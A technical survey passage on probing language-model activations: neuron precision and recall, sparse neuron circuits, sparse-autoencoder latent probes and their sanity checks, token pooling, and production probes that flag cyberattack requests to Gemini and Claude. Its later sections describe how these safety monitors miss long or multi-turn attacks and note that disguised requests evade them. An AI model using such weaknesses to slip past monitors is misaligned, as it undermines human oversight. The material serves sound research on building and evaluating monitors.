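Precision and recall can show how a neuron's feature differs from the label. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with high recall but low precision for passive verbs. It fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in clauses that describe a noun, so its feature is apparently broader than the label. Another neuron had high precision but low recall for verbs in general. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or certain participles, so its feature is narrower than the label.

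All the compound-word neurons also had higher recall than precision, probably because they fire on unrelated phrases. The false positives usually show why precision is low. If they resemble the true positives, the label is probably too narrow, and if they have nothing in common, the neuron is probably polysemantic.

A lower cutoff finds more of the positive examples but usually produces more false positives. Giving positive examples more weight during training has a similar effect. A researcher should therefore try several cutoffs before concluding that a neuron's feature is too broad or too narrow.

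### Rare properties

As the German example showed, a probe with a high F1 on balanced data can give mostly false alarms when the property is rare. If r is the recall, f is the share of negatives that the probe wrongly flags, and π is the share of all tokens that are positive, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table shows what happens to a probe with 95% recall and 3% false positives as the property becomes rarer.

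| Positive tokens | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 0.96 |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 0.86 |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 0.39 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.06 |

If 1 in 1,000 tokens is positive, a million tokens contain 1,000 positives, of which the probe finds 950. It also wrongly flags 29,970 of the 999,000 negatives, so only about one flag in 33 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3% to below 0.1%. A small test set cannot confirm such a low rate. Even a probe with no false positives on 1,000 negatives could easily have a false positive rate of 0.2% in general.

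Hard negatives don't solve this problem, because they leave out most of the ordinary text on which a neuron might fire. Random negatives, however, include few examples of any rare kind of text that the neuron confuses with the feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. In the full text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare compared with ordinary text that they had barely affected the score.

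Shabalin and Piotrowski report an even larger discrepancy in recent models. They probed for 1,500 two-word phrases, and the selected neurons had an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that activated each neuron most strongly contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features.

Both neuron results can be correct, because an AUC of 0.988 still means that about 1.2% of negatives score higher than a typical positive. If the phrase occurs once in a million tokens, roughly 12,000 other tokens will score higher than it does. The result also fits the 2023 finding that individual compound-word neurons are polysemantic. Gemma 4 26B A4B did better, and its top example contained the target phrase for 20.1% of phrases. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them on each token, so it may have more room for specialised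 ones.

### Sparse circuits of neurons

A sparse probe chooses neurons that predict a label, but a researcher can also choose neurons by their effect on the model's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this to look for circuits, small parts of a model that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. Many researchers had assumed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful, and had turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead.

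Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents", and "is" higher than "are" after "The parent". They measured this as the score for the correct verb minus the score for the incorrect one. To estimate each neuron's contribution to this difference, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two inputs by an estimate of how strongly the difference depends on that activation. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions and set all the others to their average values.

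Their measure of success is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the full model's average preference for the correct verb, m_none is its preference when every neuron is fixed at its average, and m_circuit is its preference when only the circuit's neurons are free to vary. If these are 4, 0 and 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and fixing only those neurons at their averages removed almost all of the preference. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower, out of about 459,000 feed-forward neurons in the model. The attention layers kept running as usual, so the circuit does not fully explain how the model chooses a verb.

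Two changes produced smaller neuron circuits than earlier researchers had found. The first was to measure activations before the MLP's second matrix mixes the neurons together, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLP's outputs. The second was a better method of estimating each neuron's effect. With both changes, neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits made from sparse-autoencoder latents.

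In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

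These results are compatible with superposition. A polysemantic neuron can be useful in many circuits, as long as its other features are usually absent from the test sentences. The agreement test also used simple templates, and a circuit of 200 neurons is still too large for a person to understand easily.

A few neurons can also reproduce a model's behaviour without reproducing its activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. In Gemma 3 4B, the resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, but the transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs much more accurately. Without the trained correction, the neurons did worse on both measures.

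## Sparse probes on sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse probe on neurons often needs several neurons because each neuron mixes several features. If a sparse autoencoder represents each feature with its own latent, a single latent should be enough. This would help most when labelled examples are scarce. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights to estimate, one for each entry in a token's activation vector. A probe on a well-matched latent only requires choosing that latent and a cutoff for it.

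A sparse autoencoder computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain any information that the vector lacks. They can make information easier to find, but they usually lose some of it because the reconstruction is imperfect. Researchers therefore need to compare latents with ordinary probes to find out whether latents make better signals.

### How the probe works

Kantamneni and colleagues used this procedure:

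1. Run the model on every labelled text and save one layer's residual stream vector at the last token, when the model has read the whole text.
2. Pass each vector through the autoencoder's encoder, which gives thousands of latents per text, most of them zero.
3. Calculate each latent's average on the positive and on the negative training examples, and keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference.
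4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those k latents, choosing the strength of the penalty on validation examples.
5. Calculate the AUC on held-out examples.

Dense latents, which are active on a large share of inputs, can distort the third step. As with neurons, the difference of averages doesn't account for how much activations vary within each class, so a dense latent with large, noisy activations can outrank one that separates the classes almost perfectly. With k = 16 the probe will probably include both, but with k = 1 it will use only the dense one.

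### Comparison with ordinary probes

Each of the 113 datasets poses a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a text contains a particular compound word. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the latent probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

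In preliminary tests, probes did better with autoencoders that keep more latents active per token, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used the least sparse autoencoder available at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents), with k = 16 and k = 128.

They then tested whether adding latent probes would help a researcher who already has the five ordinary methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, once with only the ordinary methods available and once with the latent probes as well. This is fairer than comparing the best test scores, because a researcher has to choose a method before seeing the test set.

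With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the selection picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding options can lower test AUC because each one is another chance for a probe to do well on the validation examples by luck. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because the best latent probe also did worse than the ordinary probes in a direct comparison.

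Plenty of balanced data may be the setting where latents have the least to offer, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried four harder ones:

| Setting | What changed | Result of using latent probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain |
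| Covariate shift | Different kinds of text at test time | Often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two settings, the paper compared one latent probe with logistic regression, because the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples and could not be used to choose a method. In some settings, selection by validation score chose latent probes for up to 40 datasets. With very few training examples, however, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the tie-breaking rule favoured latent probes.

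Kantamneni and colleagues repeated every setting except covariate shift on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar results. Latents gave clear gains on a few datasets with this model, but not on average. The researchers also used Gemma-2-2B to compare eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

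These results are strong evidence that latents from this generation of autoencoders are not better classifier inputs in general. They are weaker evidence that the autoencoders failed to find the model's features because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even the true features might give a probe only a small advantage over a good linear method.

### When the inputs change

Kantamneni and colleagues used eight of the datasets to test covariate shift, where the test inputs differ from the training inputs but the question stays the same. For instance, they translated the texts or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. One might expect latents to cope well with this, since a latent for a concept should not depend on the wording.

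The best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its automatically generated description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not refer to language.

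Another possible cause is that the probe relies on latents that only happen to correlate with the label in the training data. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the least relevant ones. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on the shifted examples by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. Pruning failed on a third task, identifying politicians, apparently because the probe needed all eight latents.

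Even the gains that did occur were much smaller than the loss from the shift. The descriptions were also an unreliable guide. For "living room", the latent ranked last is described as responding to laboratory equipment, yet its AUC of 0.65 on the French text was the highest of the eight. So irrelevant latents explain some of the loss, but the main problem seems to be that the relevant latents are narrower than their descriptions suggest.

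### Using latents to check a dataset

Latents are useful for finding faults in data because a person can look up what a latent responds to. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single latent reached an AUC of 0.82 on this task, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

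Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. It fired on some sentences that the dataset labels as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models labeled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from the dataset's on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent matched the majority label most often, followed by a 128-latent probe and then ordinary logistic regression. This may be because a probe with fewer parameters has less capacity to learn the errors in its training labels.

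Ordinary probes could find the same faults, though. Logistic regression also flagged the mislabelled CoLA sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression probe for detecting ChatGPT text over millions of tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Latents are mostly just more convenient here, because public databases already contain descriptions and examples for many of them.

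### Why others found an advantage

Two earlier groups had reported that latents make better probes. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage on one synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, rather than only its activation on the last token. This makes sense for latents because the maximum shows whether a feature appeared.

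Bricken and colleagues also took the maximum of each entry of the ordinary activation vector across tokens. This makes much less sense, because individual entries of the residual stream have no particular meaning. The maxima may also come from different tokens, so the resulting vector may not resemble the model's state at any point in the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on a random sample of their datasets. Latent probes beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. When the latent probes used the maximum over all tokens and the ordinary probes still used the last one, the figure rose to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, which learns two vectors, q and v, and calculates

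score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe measures at each token. With this option available, latent probes won on only 8.7% of datasets. More than half of their apparent advantage came from comparing a method that uses the whole text with one that uses a single token.

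Gallifant and colleagues had reported a larger advantage for latent probes in 2025 on datasets related to safety. Their latent probes combined tokens, while their ordinary probes used a single token. The latent probes also used every latent instead of choosing k, and replaced each activation with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried thresholding on their own datasets, it made the latent probes worse.

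### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers also use sparse probing to compare autoencoders. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for this purpose, includes a sparse probing test with five datasets on professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. For each label, the test picks the k latents whose average activations differ most between the classes, fits a linear probe to them and reports its accuracy. High accuracy at k = 1 is supposed to show that the concept has its own latent.

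Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder has to learn meaningful features to score well. They trained three kinds of partly random autoencoder alongside normal ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent contributes a fixed random direction to the reconstruction, but the encoder can still learn when to activate it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each latent's direction can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
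- **Frozen encoder:** each latent reads a fixed random direction of the activation vector, and training sets only its activation threshold and its decoder direction.

The table shows the average accuracy for one common autoencoder design with about 160 active latents per token. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Autoencoder | Gemma-2-2B layer 12, k = 1 | k = 5 | Gemma-2-2B layer 19, k = 1 | k = 5 | Llama-3-8B layer 16, k = 1 | k = 5 |
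|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Across two designs and all three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons at k = 1. Korznikov and colleagues therefore go somewhat too far in concluding that the baselines match trained autoencoders, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing.

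The two frozen-decoder baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A sparse probe uses only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and both baselines have a trained encoder. In the soft-frozen baseline, the decoder directions can still move considerably. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a feature direction perpendicular to it, the latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature.

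The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for probing. With a single latent (k = 1), it achieved between 62% and 80% of the trained autoencoder's margin over random guessing, even though its encoder directions were not learned. An accuracy of 0.7 from one latent is therefore poor evidence by itself that the autoencoder found a feature.

The same problem affects other tests. Automatically generated descriptions predicted the activity of latents from the soft-frozen decoder about as well as that of fully trained latents (0.88 against 0.90). In a separate test on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones.

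### Why random latents can predict labels

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates the scores, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. A latent may match the labels only in the training sample, or a random direction may happen to carry real information about the concept. Testing on held-out examples exposes only the first kind of match.

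If m latents have nothing to do with a label, the highest correlation that any of them has with it on n examples is roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

For 16,384 latents and 100 examples, as in the earlier example of pure-noise neurons, this gives 0.44, which is slightly too high. Raising the number of latents to a million increases it to 0.53, while using 1,024 examples with the original 16,384 latents reduces it to 0.14. SAEBench scores its probes on held-out examples, so such accidental matches cannot explain accuracies well above 0.5.

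A random direction can carry information about a class if it points slightly towards the difference between the two class averages. Suppose the averages are 8 standard deviations apart in activation space, and the variation within each class is the same in every direction. A linear probe on the whole vector would be almost perfectly accurate. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, a typical random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the difference between the averages. The best of 73,728 random directions, the number of latents in the Gemma autoencoders, has a similarity of about 0.10. Along that direction, the averages are about 0.8 standard deviations apart, and a simple cutoff classifies about 65% of examples correctly.

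That accuracy would be the same on new examples, because the direction separates the classes. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make the effect stronger. If the same activity were spread evenly over only 100 dimensions, the best random direction would have a similarity of about 0.45 and an accuracy of about 96%.

More test data therefore doesn't solve this problem. A researcher needs to run the same selection on random latents and see how much better the trained ones do. This baseline should have as many random candidates as the autoencoder has latents, unlike the earlier baseline of a few random neurons, because searching over so many candidates produces much of the score.

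### How reliable the benchmark is

Small differences between SAEBench scores can also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for 95% confidence that the difference is real. He also tested a newer version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

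| Test | Average accuracy | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Five datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Five datasets, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |

At k = 1, the original test cannot reliably detect a difference of 0.03 between two single runs, which is about the gap between the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds, which makes smaller differences meaningful, but noise in the test may still partly explain why the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder score so closely. The gap of 0.08 for the frozen encoder is harder to attribute to noise.

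Low noise doesn't guarantee that a test can rank similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three seeds each. In this design, the first latents must be able to reconstruct the activations without the rest. On the original test at k = 1, a different variant scored best for each seed. The 113-dataset version detected a small real difference between the variants at k = 1 and k = 5, but not at k = 16.

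Sparse probing does better in a test on synthetic data. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, then compared their probing scores with how closely their latents matched the true features. At k = 1, the rank correlation was 0.70 for common features that the autoencoders had the capacity to learn. It was 0.01 for features that were too rare for them to learn, as it should be. So sparse probing can be used to tell better autoencoders from worse ones, even though a random one also scores above chance. At k = 16, the test became too easy. Nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% accuracy on single common features, despite large differences in how well they had recovered the true features.

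### Reading a score at k = 1

A high k = 1 score on held-out examples shows that one latent separates the positive examples from the negative ones in that dataset. If random latents score much lower, the difference shows that training the autoencoder made the information easier to read.

The latent may still respond to something else that differs between the classes. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, the same latent had an AUC of about 0.99 for three different categories of news story, apparently because the texts differed in length. A latent can also respond to only part of a concept, like the English-only latent for "living room", or fire on kinds of text missing from the negative examples. The score also can't show whether the model uses the latent's direction. Testing that requires an intervention.

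A high score doesn't show that the latent is a fixed part of the model's representation, because another autoencoder trained on the same activations might divide them up differently.

### Do the same latents reappear?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only their random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if the decoder direction of any latent in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), while 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

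Other studies have found much less agreement. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found only about 30% of latents were shared between runs. The models, dictionary sizes and matching criteria vary between studies, so neither figure is a general rate. Agreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. In the GPT-2 tests, an older design with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

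The unstable latents were usually less important. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable latents worsened the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency.

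Taken together, the unstable latents occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. If several related features lie in one plane, many different sets of directions can describe that plane, and each training run may settle on a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features shared a plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 almost always did. A probe could therefore need one latent for a property in one autoencoder and two in another, even though both autoencoders contain the same information.

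How often latents reappear also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well.

An autoencoder can be good enough for probing with far less training data than it needs for its individual latents to be reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Probing accuracy at k = 1 stayed about the same throughout, and was sometimes higher with less data. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents trained on 5 million tokens strictly matched latents in the 500-million-token version, compared with 29% of those trained on 50 million.

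More training data doesn't fully remove the problem. In the GPT-2 tests, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. A researcher who wants to make claims about particular latents can train several autoencoders and keep the latents that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from such latents. After brief further training, these autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as normal ones.

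Changing how the autoencoder calculates its latents may also help. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a sparse-coding search for each input's coefficients. They argue that an encoder's quick estimates are often inaccurate and that training on them makes separate runs learn different dictionaries. On one synthetic dataset, searching for better coefficients while keeping a trained dictionary fixed raised the correlation with the true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98.

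Choi and colleagues used the search throughout training and added a penalty for similar directions being active together. This recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On real vision and language models, agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for dictionary directions and 35.9% higher for coefficients than the average agreement across six autoencoder designs. The search takes many steps per input, while an encoder takes one, which is a disadvantage for a probe that has to run on every token.

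## Choosing which tokens, layers and examples to sample

A probe scores one activation vector at a time, but a text of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 of them in every layer. To score the whole text, a researcher has to choose which tokens and layers to probe and how to combine the scores. The training examples determine which kinds of text the combined score is reliable for.

### Combining scores across tokens

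Let xₜ be the activation vector at token t of a text with T tokens, and let w be the probe's weights. The probe's score for token t is then w · xₜ. The table lists the usual ways to turn the T token scores into one score for the whole text. Most of them appear in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

| Method | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | w · x_T |
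| Mean | (1/T) Σₜ w · xₜ |
| Maximum | maxₜ w · xₜ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest mean score of any m consecutive tokens |
| Moving average | maxₜ eₜ, where eₜ = α(w · xₜ) + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁ |
| Attention | Σₜ aₜ(v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ) |

The last token is a reasonable choice because attention layers can move information to it from the whole text, but the model may not have carried forward the information the probe needs. Attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, helped ordinary probes match autoencoder latents.

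Like Bricken and colleagues, some researchers instead take the maximum of each entry of the activation vector across tokens, then apply the probe. This order matters for a maximum, although a linear probe gives the same result whether it is applied before or after taking a mean. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used the entry-by-entry maximum on sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance records. This method worked best for the social and governance labels, but using the last token was best for the environmental one.

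A probe should combine tokens the same way during training and use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and applied them to every token. Taking the maximum over tokens lowered the AUC in every case, while taking the mean made no significant difference for sentiment.

### One strong token among 10,000

Suppose that harmless tokens have independent scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that one token in a text of 10,000 scores 10. That token raises the text's mean score by 10/10,000, or 0.001. The means of harmless texts of this length vary by about 0.01, so the token can't be detected from the mean. It is easy to detect from the maximum, because the highest score in a harmless text is typically just under 4.

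Attention pooling falls between the two. If q · x is 10 for the strong token and 0 for the others, the strong token gets 69% of the weight in a text of 10,000 tokens but only 2% in a text of a million.

With the maximum, each additional token makes a false alarm more likely. About one harmless token in 32,000 scores above a cutoff of 4.

| Length of harmless text | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
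| 100 tokens | 0.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 3% |
| 10,000 tokens | 27% |
| 100,000 tokens | 96% |

If scores followed a bell curve, a slightly higher cutoff would be enough to control false alarms on long texts. A cutoff of 4.75 standard deviations above the mean would limit the chance of any false alarm to about 1% over 10,000 tokens, and a cutoff of 5.6 would do so over a million. Real scores can have far more extreme outliers than a bell curve predicts, so researchers need to measure the false alarm rate on long harmless texts.

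A rolling mean suppresses isolated signals as well as isolated outliers. Over ten tokens, a single token that scores 10 adds only 1 to the mean, and a harmless text of 10,000 tokens will usually contain a window that reaches a mean of 1 by chance. A run of ten tokens that each score 2 has a rolling mean of 2, which is easy to detect, although the plain maximum would miss the run.

### The Gemini probes

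Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because legitimate security questions look very similar.

The probes read one layer halfway through the model. The listed training data consists of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. The main experiments used no long prompts for training, but the tests included long prompts made by adding whole code repositories to a short request. The harmless prompts made this way averaged over 900,000 tokens.

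Most of the designs first pass each activation vector through a small neural network, which gives a new vector yₜ, and then use ten "heads", each with its own weights. The MultiMax design adds up the heads' separate maxima:

score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Rolling attention computes an attention-weighted average in each ten-token window and takes the highest. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program, building on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at ones based on maxima.

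The table gives the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged and the share of attacks missed. The last row shows results for a language model prompted to classify the request.

| Classifier | Short, flagged | Long, flagged | Multi-turn, flagged | Short, missed | Long, missed | Multi-turn, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8% | 14% | 99% | 63% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75% | 11% | 2% | 5% |
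| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3% | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 3% | 15% | 0.4% | 31% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11% | 9% | 3% | 26% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 7% | 10% | 5% | 32% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5% | 9% | 1% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 20% | 9% | 6% | 14% |

The mean and attention probes worked on short prompts but missed nearly all the long attacks, as the dilution in the worked example suggests. In these results the attention probe missed attacks, although Kramár and colleagues at one point attribute false alarms on long prompts to attention. Taking maxima fixed the misses but caused false alarms. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long harmless ones. Rolling attention was a good compromise, and the researchers selected it for further experiments.

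No design solved the multi-turn problem. The moving average missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations. The false-positive rates on multi-turn conversations are also rough. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe's failures on long prompts, but it took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. Rolling attention achieved most of the same benefit with only short training prompts. AlphaEvolve's design is a less clear example of this, because the search used some long prompts to score candidate designs.

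Long prompts are the main reason to avoid plain attention probes. On 12 public datasets without a shift to long prompts, attention probes on Gemma-2-9B were among the best designs. Their median AUC was about 0.03 higher than logistic regression's, and the versions that took maxima did slightly worse than plain attention.

Whether the best probes match a language model depends on the weight given to false alarms relative to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues combined all the test sets into one weighted error. When a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.0% and the rolling attention probe 2.6%. When it counted 50 times as much, the probe had the lower error, 0.9% against 1.3%. People who disguise their requests can still get past all of these classifiers.

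### A cheap probe before a costlier classifier

A cascade uses the probe for easy cases and a language model for uncertain ones. Kramár and colleagues used two cutoffs. A prompt below the lower one passes, a prompt above the upper one triggers an alarm, and the language model decides the rest. If the probe sends a share f of the prompts to the language model, the cost per prompt is roughly

probe cost + f × language model cost

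Because a probe adds so little computation, f determines nearly all of the total.

A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and left the rest to a probe had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. A cascade can be more accurate than its language model because the probe gets some prompts right that the language model gets wrong. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy, which is fairly weak because the error bars overlap and Kramár and colleagues found the best cutoffs by looking at test results.

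*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade on a month of real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then averaged the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used about 40 times less compute than running an earlier classifier on everything. Running that classifier on only 5.5% of traffic would reduce compute about 18-fold, so some of the saving probably came from a more efficient classifier.

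Averaging helped because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. Their scores on a test set were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. However, the second stage cannot correct the probe's misses, because it only receives text that the probe passes on. The probe's cutoff therefore has to be low, which lets through many false alarms.

### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a probe at each of several depths, comparing the probes' scores on validation examples, and testing only the best one on new examples. The best depth depends on the property being probed. In Qwen3-1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a probe related to the model's training cutoff was already near its best in early layers. A probe for whether an answer was correct peaked in the middle layers, and one that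 separated refusals from wrong answers peaked at the last layer.

These peaks can be too flat to show which layer is best. When probes predicted correctness on obscure questions, nearly every layer scored within one standard deviation of the best. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) probed four layers for signs that an AI agent had read planted instructions, and the AUC ranged only from 0.948 to 0.972. A middle layer is therefore a reasonable default if there isn't enough data to compare layers. Kramár and colleagues used a middle layer, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used layer 31 of 80.

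As with neurons, choosing a layer by its test score makes a probe look better than it is. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this by comparing the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on separate data. The best layer's score was too high by 0.001 to 0.019 on average, depending on the task. This error is small, but many of the differences between probes are also small.

Choosing a probe's regularisation strength by validation AUC requires a rule for breaking ties. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the two classes were so easy to separate that the probe reached a validation AUC of about 1 at every strength. Software that took the first option on the list would have chosen the strongest penalty, which reduced the probe to the difference between the class averages. The paper instead broke ties by choosing the strength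 with the lowest validation loss.

### When more layers help

A probe can read several layers at once by joining their activation vectors into one long vector. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe using all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of harmful exchanges, and that probes using fewer layers missed more. In the test for planted instructions, however, joining three adjacent layers lowered the average AUC from 0.964 to 0.956. Adjacent layers contain much of the same information, so joining them gives the probe more weights to estimate but little new information. That comparison also used fixed training settings, which may not have suited the larger probe.

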